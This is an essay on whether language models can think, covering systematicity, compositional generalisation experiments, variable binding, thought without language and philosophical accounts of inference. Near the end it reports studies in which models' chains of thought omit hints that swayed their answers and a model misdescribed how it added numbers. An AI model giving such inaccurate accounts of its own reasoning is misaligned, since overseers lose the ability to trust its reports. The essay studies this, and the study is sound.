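One explanation of why people can recombine concepts is that they think in a mental language, often called Mentalese. The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived this old idea in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* identifies two central claims. The first is about attitudes such as belief:

X believes that p if and only if X stands in the belief relation to a mental representation that means that p.

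The second is that these representations are compositional. A complex one is built from simpler ones, and its meaning depends on the meanings and arrangement of its parts. Someone who can think that John loves Mary has mental words for John, Mary and loving, and can rearrange them to think that Mary loves John. The hypothesis also explains how a finite mind could have endlessly many thoughts, such as thoughts about John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter, and so on.

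The language of thought is only one explanation of the ability that the generality constraint describes. Maps also have parts that can be rearranged, since a map that can show a church north of a river can also show the river north of the church. But no ordinary map shows that either the church or the bridge is closed. Many cognitive scientists therefore think people use several kinds of mental representation, some like sentences and others like maps or pictures.

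### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used the language of thought to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. They called the link between thinking that John loves Mary and thinking that Mary loves John *systematicity*. In outline, their argument is:

1. It is a psychological law, not a coincidence, that human thought is systematic.
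2. A theory of the mind must explain this law.
3. The only way to explain it is to say that thoughts are made of mental symbols with a compositional meaning.
4. If a neural network has such symbols, it is just one way of building a symbolic machine.
5. If it doesn't have them, it can't explain why thought is systematic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that someone could just as well build a neural network that represents John loving Mary but can't represent Mary loving John. They didn't claim that a network could never behave systematically. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the objection with a language of only four sentences. A list of the four would be enough to use the language, but if every speaker knew all four, the list wouldn't explain why nobody knew only three.

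Critics have mostly attacked the third and fourth steps. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed how a network could combine concepts without storing them as separate symbols. It would represent "John loves Mary" partly by the sum

john ⊗ lover + mary ⊗ beloved,

where each name stands for a vector and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The result is a single pattern with no separate piece for John. Yet if the vectors for "lover" and "beloved" have length one and are at right angles, multiplying the pattern by "lover" gives back exactly the vector for John. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that such patterns have structure only in an extended sense and can't explain systematic inference. The philosopher Murat Aydede thinks they may simply be another way of having a language of thought.

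Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a programmer could add a rule allowing "John" only as the lover. But they argue that such a rule would complicate the system and need a special reason, so symbolic systems are systematic by default.

A network that implements a symbolic machine would still meet the generality constraint, so the dilemma does not rule out thought in language models. Such a network would not give psychology an alternative to symbols, but if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right about people, brains implement a symbolic machine too. Whether language models meet this criterion therefore depends on whether they can in fact recombine what they represent.

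### Learning an invented language

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They showed 25 people 14 examples from an invented language and asked them to interpret 10 new instructions. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax blicket" means three red circles and "kiki" means a green circle, then "kiki blicket" should mean three green circles. The participants gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time.

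Lake and Baroni then trained a standard transformer on a long series of such languages, each with randomly generated rules, so that it had to work out the rules from the examples in its input. The best version got every answer right when it gave its most probable response, and 82.4% right when they sampled from its responses. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, but this is weak evidence of a human-like process, because they had put such mistakes in its training data.

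Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the examples from the original test and changed the question. Of 100 randomly generated questions, the network answered 51 correctly however the researchers matched words to colours, and 25 incorrectly every time. On one question, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had to use in a new way was green but 16% when it was yellow. It could learn a word for repeating a circle any number of times from two to eight, but not once or nine times. They also trained new versions on data with no rule for repeating something four times, and those versions couldn't reliably learn one.

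*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that such networks succeed only in a very narrow setting. By contrast, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained on many tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

The network's trouble with "four times" is serious, since someone who understands "three times" and "five times" shouldn't need to be taught "four times". Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't run their new tests on people, but it would be surprising if people failed in the same way. The failures refute the claim that Lake and Baroni's training produces full systematicity. But the network was small and was trained only on these little languages, so its failures provide little evidence about a model trained on trillions of words.

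### How a transformer keeps track of variables

To recombine concepts, a system must keep track of which ones go together. Otherwise it could not distinguish "the red cup is on the blue table" from "the blue cup is on the red table". Computer scientists call this *variable binding*, because a program has to store which value belongs to which variable.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 450,000 short programs. A program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", and the network had to give the value of w. To do this, it had to trace the variable back to a number, through up to four steps, and ignore lines that weren't part of that chain.

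The model learned in three stages. At first it learned only that the answer was a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Then its accuracy jumped to 56% because it had learned to guess the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, where the answer often was. Much later in training, its accuracy rose again, ending above 99.9% on programs it hadn't seen, whichever line the answer was on.

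To find out how the network did this, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differed only in the starting number, such as "k = 2" and "k = 7". They copied activity from the second run into the first, one place at a time. If the network then answered 7, that place carried the value. In programs where guessing from the early lines didn't work, the value moved along the chain line by line as it went up through the middle layers.

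The network also represented variable names and values in different parts of its activity. Changing only the part for values had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and changing only the part for names did so in 87%. This is close to meeting Evans's requirement, since the network could combine any name with any value.

The finished network kept using its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still sent that number almost directly to the end, and it used the general method only when the shortcut would fail. So finding a shortcut inside a model doesn't show that the model lacks a general method. The test programs had chains no longer than those in training, so the results don't show what the network would do with a chain of ten steps.

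Large language models seem to do something similar with ordinary sentences. Millière and Buckner describe work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that models add matching tags to the vectors for things that belong together. When a model reads that Ana lives in Lisbon and Ben lives in Oslo, one tag links Ana to Lisbon and another links Ben to Oslo.

### New sentence structures

Transformers easily use a new word in a familiar kind of sentence, but researchers have often found them bad at using a familiar phrase in a new position. COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical notation, has 21 categories. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), 18 of them test new uses of words and only three test new structures, so other researchers added 17 structural categories in a later test, SLOG.

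In one structural category, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear in the training sentences only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate." The network must then interpret a sentence with such a phrase as its subject, such as "The pizza in the oven burned." Standard transformers originally scored 0%. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) takes such results to show that the task is hard for purely neural networks. It cites scores of 40.6% for transformers and 70.8% for systems with built-in knowledge of grammar.

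Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, suspected that the training sentences were the problem instead. These contained hundreds of nouns but only about three ways of building a noun phrase, so little in the training data would lead a network to treat all noun phrases as interchangeable. The researchers added other kinds of noun phrase but never put the tested kind in the subject position. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

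| Training sentences | Accuracy on the new structure |
|---|---|
| Simple nouns, with "on a mat" only in objects | 1.7% |
| + phrases like "eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% |
| + the same kind of phrase in objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses ("that walked") | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two invented kinds of phrase | 92.4% |

More data of the same kind didn't help. The first row already includes extra sentences made by swapping words, which enlarged the original training set by 60%. Adding verb tenses, which doesn't introduce new kinds of noun phrase, made a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Moisio and colleagues separately varied the number of words and the number of structures in a simpler artificial language. The networks learned to generalise to new structures about as well as to new words.

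These results undermine the claim that transformers can't generalise to new structures. A network still needs enough variety in its training data, but a child might need varied examples too, and ordinary English has many more kinds of noun phrase than these training sets had.

### Do people meet the constraint in full?

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* defines structural generalization as the ability to apply a finite set of rules correctly to *any* new combination. People don't meet that standard. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit ran away" follows the rules of English, but most readers lose track of who bit whom. People also made mistakes in Lake and Baroni's simple language about a fifth of the time. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic human thought is.

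The usual defence is that people have the competence but are hindered by limits of memory or attention. As evidence, a reader with a pencil can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse ran away. A fair test should make the same allowance for models by checking whether they do better with more time and a chain of thought. But such limits can't explain every failure. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that limited memory can't be why Lake and Baroni's network failed to learn a word for repeating a circle *once*.

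Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported another failure in 2023. GPT-4 could usually name a celebrity's parent, but was much worse at naming the celebrity when given the parent's name. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. This is a failure of recall, and it doesn't show that the model violates the generality constraint, which is about which thoughts a thinker can have. If the prompt states the relationship in one direction, models can usually answer in the other. Human recall can also depend on direction, as people find it much harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

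If the constraint requires every possible combination, it is an ideal that people don't fully meet. If it requires only wide recombination and allows some lapses, people meet it, and the evidence suggests that large language models do too. Recombination isn't enough for thought under either version, since a spreadsheet can put any number in any cell. Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that inference follows the form of mental sentences, which is a further condition.

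### Thinking without language

Fodor's Mentalese is distinct from any spoken language. People who have never heard of Fodor often also think that thought is separate from language, and some of them conclude that a language model can't think because it has only language.

There is good evidence that thought and language are separate in adult brains. In 2024, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this evidence and argued that language is mainly a tool for communicating thoughts, not for having them. Part of their evidence comes from people with global aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to speak and understand language because of brain damage, often from a stroke. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles and work out what someone else believes.

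In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe damage to the language areas of the brain. The men had trouble with sentences in which grammar alone shows who did what to whom, such as "The man killed the lion." Yet they could do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and calculations with brackets. They could still recombine numbers systematically, though they could no longer do this with words.

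Brain imaging also suggests that thought is separate from language. Fedorenko and colleagues locate each volunteer's language areas by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to strings of made-up words. These areas respond little or not at all when the volunteer does sums or holds a pattern in memory.

This evidence shows that an adult can think without much working language. It leaves open whether language helps thought to develop, because nearly all of it is about people who learned a language before their injury or scan. Deaf children who get access to a sign language late, for instance, are often slow to pass tests about other people's false beliefs.

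Also in 2024, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this separation to language models. They distinguished *formal* competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from *functional* competence (using language to do things in the world). Formal competence includes knowing that "the keys are" is correct and "the keys is" is not. Working out from a conversation who must have the keys takes functional competence, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. They found that models had become very good at formal tasks but were still patchy on functional ones.

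This is a useful warning against taking fluent prose as proof of thought, but it doesn't support the conclusion that language models can't think, and Mahowald and colleagues didn't draw that conclusion. They suggested that models might need separate mechanisms for language and thinking, which could develop in training or be built in by design. Their definition of functional competence includes reasoning, so the mathematical results of 2026 meet it.

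### Trained on language, or working only in language?

The argument against language models goes like this:

1. In people, thinking depends on brain systems other than the language system.
2. A language model is trained on language.
3. So a language model has a counterpart of the language system only, and can't think.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because we can't infer how a system works just from what it learned from. Two people who play chess by post exchange only letters and numbers, but each thinks about the board. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves and still came to represent a board. To support the conclusion, a critic needs evidence that the processing inside language models is only about words.

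The evidence so far suggests that large language models can represent concepts separately from any particular language. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the same internal activity appeared each time, including patterns for smallness, for opposites and for largeness. Other patterns tracked the language of the question and helped select the word for "large" in that language. When the researchers replaced the pattern for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more of its patterns between languages than a smaller model did.

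Clément Dumas and colleagues ran a related test on several open models. They recorded a model's internal activity as it translated one word and inserted it while the model was translating another. They could change the concept the model expressed without changing the language of its answer, and could also change the language while keeping the concept. When they averaged the activity for one concept across several languages and inserted that, the model translated the concept at least as well as it did with activity from a single language. That would be hard to explain if the model had a separate concept for each language.

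A pattern shared by English, French and Chinese may still be a pattern for the meaning of *words*, and so not independent of language. But other work suggests that the sharing extends further. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that language models also place sums and computer code near English descriptions of the same content, and that models with vision or hearing do something similar with images and sounds.

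None of this shows that models are independent of language. The activity they share across languages often favors English, probably because so much of their training text is English. Anthropic's researchers also said their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Models also depend on language because they do much of their longer reasoning in the text of a chain of thought. Varley's patients could calculate without sentences, but a model that couldn't write anything down would lose many of its best results. This is a real difference between people and current models, but it would be odd to make reasoning without language a condition of thought, because someone who could solve problems only by talking them through would still be thinking.

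In work published in 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a separate language system inside 18 language models by comparing their responses to sentences and to made-up words, as Fedorenko does with people. They found units that responded mainly to language, and disabling them damaged the models' language much more than disabling the same number of random units. In some models, but not others, they also found units specialised for reasoning or for thinking about other people. A critic who insists on a separate system for thinking would therefore have to accept that some language models meet the condition. The critic would also have to defend the condition itself, because the separation could be just a fact about how human brains are organised.

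## Inference and responding to reasons

To reason, a thinker must be able not only to combine concepts but also to move from some thoughts to another because the first ones support it. Philosophers call this move an inference. Boghossian (2012) gives an example in *What is inference?* He wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet, and this affects which shoes he puts on.

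Thoughts can also follow one another without such support. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", always then thinks about how much suffering there is in the world. This is an association, because the first thought causes the second without giving him a reason to believe it. Many people who say language models don't think suspect that the models only associate. Whether they are right depends on what an inference requires besides such support, which philosophers disagree about.

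### Three accounts of inference

Boghossian's own account is the strictest of the three. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, quotes his *taking condition*, which is that inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion". The thinker must also draw the conclusion because he takes the premises to support it. The depressive fails the condition because he doesn't take his own fun as evidence that others suffer. The taking needn't be conscious. Boghossian believes that a grasp of what supports what often guides people tacitly, as when someone who has had a phone for years unlocks it while thinking about something else.

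Boghossian wants to explain why we can hold people responsible for how well they reason, when nobody is to blame for digesting badly. He excludes machines because we would hold their designers or users responsible instead, and other animals because he doubts that they could have reasoned differently. He includes young children, who seem to understand the word "so" early on and whom we tell not to jump to conclusions.

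Language models also use "so" correctly, and people tell them not to jump to conclusions. If this is poor evidence that models infer, the claim that children infer needs other support. Boghossian also says he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him. He wants it for assessing beliefs and doesn't offer it as a test for thought.

The taking condition is disputed even for people. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, that belief looks like an extra premise. The thinker must then take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. Boghossian answers that the taking comes from an intuition and can guide us directly, the way a tennis player is guided by an intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left. Wright (2012) would rather drop the condition, and Smithies,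 in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't explain all the knowledge we seem to get by inference.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, replace taking with rules. On their account, a move from mental state A to mental state B is an inference if and only if:

- A and B have parts arranged as they are in a sentence.
- A rule built into the system leads from A to B because of how those parts are arranged. Apart from logical words such as "if" and "not", it doesn't matter what the parts are about.
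- No other factor is responsible for the move.

For example, a mind might have a built-in rule that a brown cow is a cow, a black chair is a chair, and so on for any adjective and noun. A rule is built into a system if the system would always follow it when it makes no errors. The thinker doesn't have to believe the rule or even be able to state it, so there is no regress.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite evidence that people follow such rules unconsciously. In one experiment, volunteers read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds. The researchers then showed them p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice, and this made them quicker to process q. Showing them q did not make them quicker to process p, whereas an association between the two would normally work in both directions.

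The philosopher Cameron Buckner has a less demanding account of inference, which includes some judgements of similarity, as Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think*. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, which can crush a lion's skull with a kick. But lions in the Selous Game Reserve have reportedly learned that giraffes can get stuck in sandy riverbeds, and they attack them there. A lioness who judges that a giraffe is like the ones that got stuck, and attacks for that reason, is making an inference in Buckner's sense, even if she uses no mental sentences or rules of logic. Another of his examples, reported by Kever (2017) in *Do animals think rationally?*, is that elephants in Kenya treat Maasai men, who sometimes kill elephants, as more dangerous than Maasai women and children or Kamba people.

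Buckner sees inference as a refined form of association, with no sharp line between the two. The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) also describes a continuum, from blind causes to conscious reasoning in words. Newen and Sreckovic, in *Rethinking Inference*, likewise deny that inference requires language or explicit rules.

Some animals do things that look close to logic. In an experiment that Melis describes, great apes watched someone hide a reward in one of two cups, but a screen kept them from seeing which one. When the experimenter showed them that one cup was empty, many immediately chose the other. This resembles the inference "A or B; not A; so B", although the apes may just have updated a mental picture. Psychologists who study animals take success on the first try as a sign of inference, and gradual improvement as a sign of association.

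Millière and Buckner apply the loosest account to language models. A model would meet it if its internal changes followed general procedures that respond to structure, and the model didn't just retrieve memorised input-output pairs. The table shows what each account admits.

| Account | People | Other animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian: taking premises to support a conclusion | Adults and children | No | No |
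| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum: built-in logical rules | Yes, even when unaware of it | Only if they have sentence-like thoughts | Only if they have sentence-like states and such rules |
| Buckner: judgements of similarity | Yes, including infants | Lions, elephants, ravens, chimpanzees | Yes, if they use general procedures |

### Must a thinker be rational?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, use the idea of inference to argue that ChatGPT doesn't think at all. Their argument is short:

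1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows because nothing can be both rational and not rational. Gottlieb and colleagues report that Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion.

The second premise depends on what ChatGPT's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang think that ChatGPT would always reason from premises about patterns in text. A belief that "wet" often comes after "it rained, so the streets are" is no reason to believe that any streets are wet. They concede that ChatGPT's conclusions might also be about words, and that it might then infer correctly, though only about words. This concession weakens their argument more than they allow, because a system that usually infers correctly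 about words is rational by their definition. The assumption that all its beliefs would be about text is also doubtful, given the evidence that networks trained on sequences can represent game boards and maps.

To support the first premise, Stoljar and Zhang imagine someone who never responds correctly to evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a step in a pupil's work as wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil inferred nothing. In their view, anyone who is irrational is making incorrect inferences, and is therefore thinking.

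They check this reply against all three accounts of inference. People can take a premise to support a conclusion when it doesn't, just as they can see a straight stick as bent while still seeing the stick. A mind could have a bad rule built in, such as one that goes from "if p then q" and "q" to "p". A lioness may attack because she has misjudged the depth of the sand, and get kicked in the head.

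The reply is right about individual inferences, but it doesn't by itself refute the first premise. Stoljar and Zhang could agree that an irrational person still thinks, but deny that a thinker could be wrong most of the time. If none of a system's steps made sense, we would have little reason to call them inferences.

Their defence of the premise has a worse problem. The premise says that a thinker must usually be right, but the individual they imagine is never right, so the example doesn't cover someone who is right a third of the time. A student in the first week of a logic course might do that badly at logic, and the example gives us no reason to say that a mind that did as badly at everything wouldn't be thinking.

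### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues argue instead that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. They count association as a kind of thinking. If the word "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers, that is an association, and we still call it thinking. Ana's daydream on the bus was also thinking of this kind.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish associations from inferences by how each can be changed. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and is sick. The smell may make them feel ill for a long time, even if they learn that somebody had poisoned the fish and that lutefisk itself is harmless. The association can be weakened by *extinction*, in which the person meets the smell repeatedly without being sick, or by *counterconditioning*, in which the smell comes with something pleasant. Inferences, by contrast, respond to reasons.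 In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's example, if you learned that bananas are really red and that you had been the victim of an elaborate prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if a move between thoughts can be changed directly only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by reasons, it is probably an association. They then go through four ways to change what a language model does:

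- **More pretraining.** A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If developers go on to train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it gradually stops. Gottlieb and colleagues call this extinction.
- **Fine-tuning on human ratings.** If people give low ratings to replies such as "that's a stupid question", the model learns not to produce them. This is counterconditioning, like giving a dog a shock when it tries to leave the yard.
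- **Changing a setting.** A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. The probability of each token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the score the network gives it and T is the temperature, so raising T gives unlikely tokens a better chance. This affects every answer at once, so it doesn't directly change any particular move. They compare it to putting electrodes in someone's brain.
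- **Talking to it.** They say that a conversation doesn't change a model by extinction or counterconditioning, but doesn't give it reasons either.

The comparison with conditioning fairly describes how training works, but not what a model has learned. A child who gets praise for correct sums may learn to add, not just to associate "7 + 5" with "12". Likewise, the small transformer learned a general method for tracing variables through a program by the same kind of training that Gottlieb and colleagues count as extinction. Their argument therefore rests mainly on the claim about talking.

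### Can a conversation give a model reasons?

Gottlieb and colleagues consider a model that reads that y is 3 when x is 1, 5 when x is 2, and 7 when x is 3. When asked for y at x = 4, the model answers 9, apparently because it has inferred that y = 2x + 1. Computer scientists call this *in-context learning* because the model picks up the pattern from the text it is given, without any change to its weights.

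The evidence supports this answer without entailing it. For any number c, the formula

y = 2x + 1 + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

fits all three pairs, and it gives 9 + 6c when x is 4. The model, like a person, seems to have settled on the simplest rule, in which c is zero. But the example is not ideal, because 3, 5, 7, 9 is a very familiar sequence, and a model could continue it out of habit. It would be more informative to ask for y when x is 10, since the rule gives 21, or to use an unfamiliar rule such as y = 37x − 17.

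Gottlieb and colleagues grant that in-context learning looks like real learning, and not much like association. Their reason for denying that it involves responding to reasons goes like this:

1. To act for a reason, one must believe it.
2. A language model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights.
3. Its weights don't change during a conversation.
4. So nothing it reads in a conversation can be a reason for which it acts.

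The second step is the weak one. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. If Ana hears that a shop has closed early and turns back, she acts for that reason, even if she forgets it by the next day. A model that plans around a meeting's new date for the rest of a conversation is in much the same position, and acting for a reason does not require more permanent storage.

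We should also expect fixed weights if a model does infer. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the rules of inference stay the same while the premises change. When Boghossian learns that it didn't rain after all, he loses a premise, and so loses that reason to think the streets are wet, but he still reasons with "if" in the same way. In a model, the weights could supply the rules and the conversation the premises.

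We can also apply the banana test. If someone tells a capable model that every y in the list was recorded one too high, it will change its answer from 9 to 8 on the first try. If first-try success counts as a sign of inference in apes, it should count as one here too.

Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether a conversation could change a model rationally by directing its attention. They say that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, so we would first need to know whether models infer. They conclude that talking to a model gives us no better evidence about what kind of mind it has. But their argument requires the stronger claim that talking to a model is not a way of giving it reasons. If we can't tell whether it is, we can't conclude that models only associate.

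Their warning against inferring too much from abilities is stronger. The human visual system solves hard problems to turn flat images into a world with depth, but a person who sees a chair hasn't inferred anything. In the same way, some part of a model might perform inferences that we shouldn't credit to the model as a whole. This justifies caution about what happens within a forward pass. The warning is less convincing when a model writes a proof for a computer to check, reads that the twelfth line doesn't follow, and rewrites that line. The whole model reads the error message, which then works as a reason to change the line.

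### When belief gets in the way of logic

Both language models and people solve logical problems better or worse depending on the subject matter, which psychologists call content effects. Logical rules shouldn't depend on subject matter, so these effects are another reason to think that models only associate, but the same reasoning would apply to people. For example, people often accept arguments like "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since grass also needs water and isn't a flower.

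Another example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. They do much better when the cards describe drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, although the logic is the same.

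In a 2024 study, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave language models problems of these kinds. Millière and Buckner report that the models, like people, did better when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. The models were also less confident on the problems that took people longer. Newer models are better at logic than those tested, but the comparison still matters because if being swayed by believability showed that models don't infer, it would show the same about people.

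Other mistakes are harder to match with human ones. A model may correctly answer whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, then fail on a slightly altered version of the question. Millière and Buckner describe such failures, which fit the sceptical view that models only interpolate. Looking inside the models is one way to test that view.

In 2025, Geonhee Kim and colleagues found parts of language models that handle syllogisms the same way whatever their subject. But knowledge of the world stored elsewhere in a model could override these parts, especially when the logical conclusion was false. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account allows for this, because a mind can have a rule built in and still break it when another system interferes, as someone can know English grammar and be unable to speak after a stroke. But their account also requires sentence-like representations,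 and Millière and Buckner consider it an open question whether transformers have these.

There may still be a difference of degree. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people judged either whether a conclusion followed or whether it was believable. They were quicker and more accurate about whether it followed. Conflicts between logic and belief interfered with their judgements of believability, but hardly affected their judgements of logic. So in people, logic sometimes interferes with judgements of belief, as well as the other way round. A similar experiment on models would show whether their logic is as automatic.

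Researchers at Anthropic traced a simpler kind of reasoning in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Internal patterns for Texas became active before it answered. When the researchers replaced these with patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model worked out the state and used it to find the capital. It also had a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", much as the network that traced variables kept its old shortcut.

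It is hard to say whether this is inference or a chain of two associations, with Dallas leading to Texas and Texas to Austin. The word "capital" helped determine which fact about Texas the model used, whereas the depressive's thought about fun leads to suffering whatever question he is trying to answer. The experiment therefore fits Buckner's account well, but it doesn't show that the model applied a formal rule, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require for inference.

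### Reasons given and reasons that worked

The same researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of patterns inside the model estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. It had apparently learned that description from people's explanations of addition, but had learned to add in some other way.

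People also give false accounts of why they did something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the rightmost pair and only 12% chose the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

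A false explanation shows that the reporter lacks access to some of the causes or misdescribes them. It doesn't show that there was no thinking, either in the model or in the patients whose brain hemispheres have been disconnected. The process itself may have been good or bad, and the model's way of adding did give the right answer.

A chain of thought is different, because the model writes it before the answer and is supposed to use it. In another 2025 study, Anthropic put hints into questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 model 39% of the time. A fair human comparison is a judge who is swayed by a newspaper article and doesn't mention it in the ruling. The ruling leaves out one cause of the decision, but the arguments in it may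 also have influenced the judge.

Millière and Buckner describe more troubling evidence that the arguments in a chain of thought sometimes contribute nothing to the answer. Whether the chain is logically valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct. Some models have done better after training on nonsensical chains of thought than on valid ones. For those models, the text must help in some way other than by stating reasons, perhaps by giving the network more steps of computation. When people work on paper, by contrast, they rely heavily at each step on what they wrote in the one before.

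This is a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as proof of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the text never matters. When a problem is too long for a single forward pass, the model has to pass its intermediate results on somehow. Researchers can test whether it does so in the words it writes by changing a number halfway through a solution and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the written steps didn't produce the answer.

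### Would the Markov argument rule out brains?

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) offers a more mathematical argument that models don't reason. It describes a language model as a *Markov kernel*, a function that assigns a probability distribution over possible outputs to each input. Here, the input x is the text so far, up to a maximum length, and κ(y | x) is the probability that y comes next. The process is "memoryless" in that nothing before x affects this probability.

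Højer takes reasoning to mean thinking in a logical and systematic way, and suggests two measures of how close a model comes to it. The first is whether the model responds in the same way to logically equivalent texts. If t rewords a text without changing its logic, the distance between the two sets of probabilities should be small:

distance(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε.

The second is whether the model draws the conclusions it should. If y follows from x by a rule such as "if p then q; p; so q", then the model should give y a high probability:

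κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ.

A perfect reasoner would have ε and δ of zero. Højer argues that nothing in a model's design or training guarantees this. Any consistency a model has comes from regularities in its training data, so Højer prefers to say that the model performs inference in the statistician's sense, meaning prediction from data.

Being a Markov process doesn't prevent a system from reasoning. A conventional computer program that proves theorems by applying logical rules is also a Markov process, because its next state depends only on its current state. Every probability in the process is 0 or 1, and the program never breaks a rule. The brain can be described in this way too. A person's next action depends on the current state of their brain and body and on what is happening around them. The past matters only through the traces it has left, such as memories, which are part of the current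 state. Similarly, the text that a model reads includes the earlier parts of the conversation.

Requiring a guarantee of logical consistency would rule out brains as well, since evolution and schooling don't provide one any more than training does. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save exactly 200 people, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most people (72%) chose the first. When the researchers described that programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. In Højer's terms, people's ε is well above zero.

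Højer could reply that people can at least follow a rule because it is a rule, while a model only reproduces regularities. But that is a claim about what happens inside a model, and describing the model as a function from texts to probabilities leaves out how it computes them. A model that had memorised every answer would fit the same description as one that had worked them all out, if both gave the same probabilities. Højer's two measures are more useful than the argument, because researchers could give people and models the same reworded problems and compare their errors.

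## Flexible behaviour directed at goals

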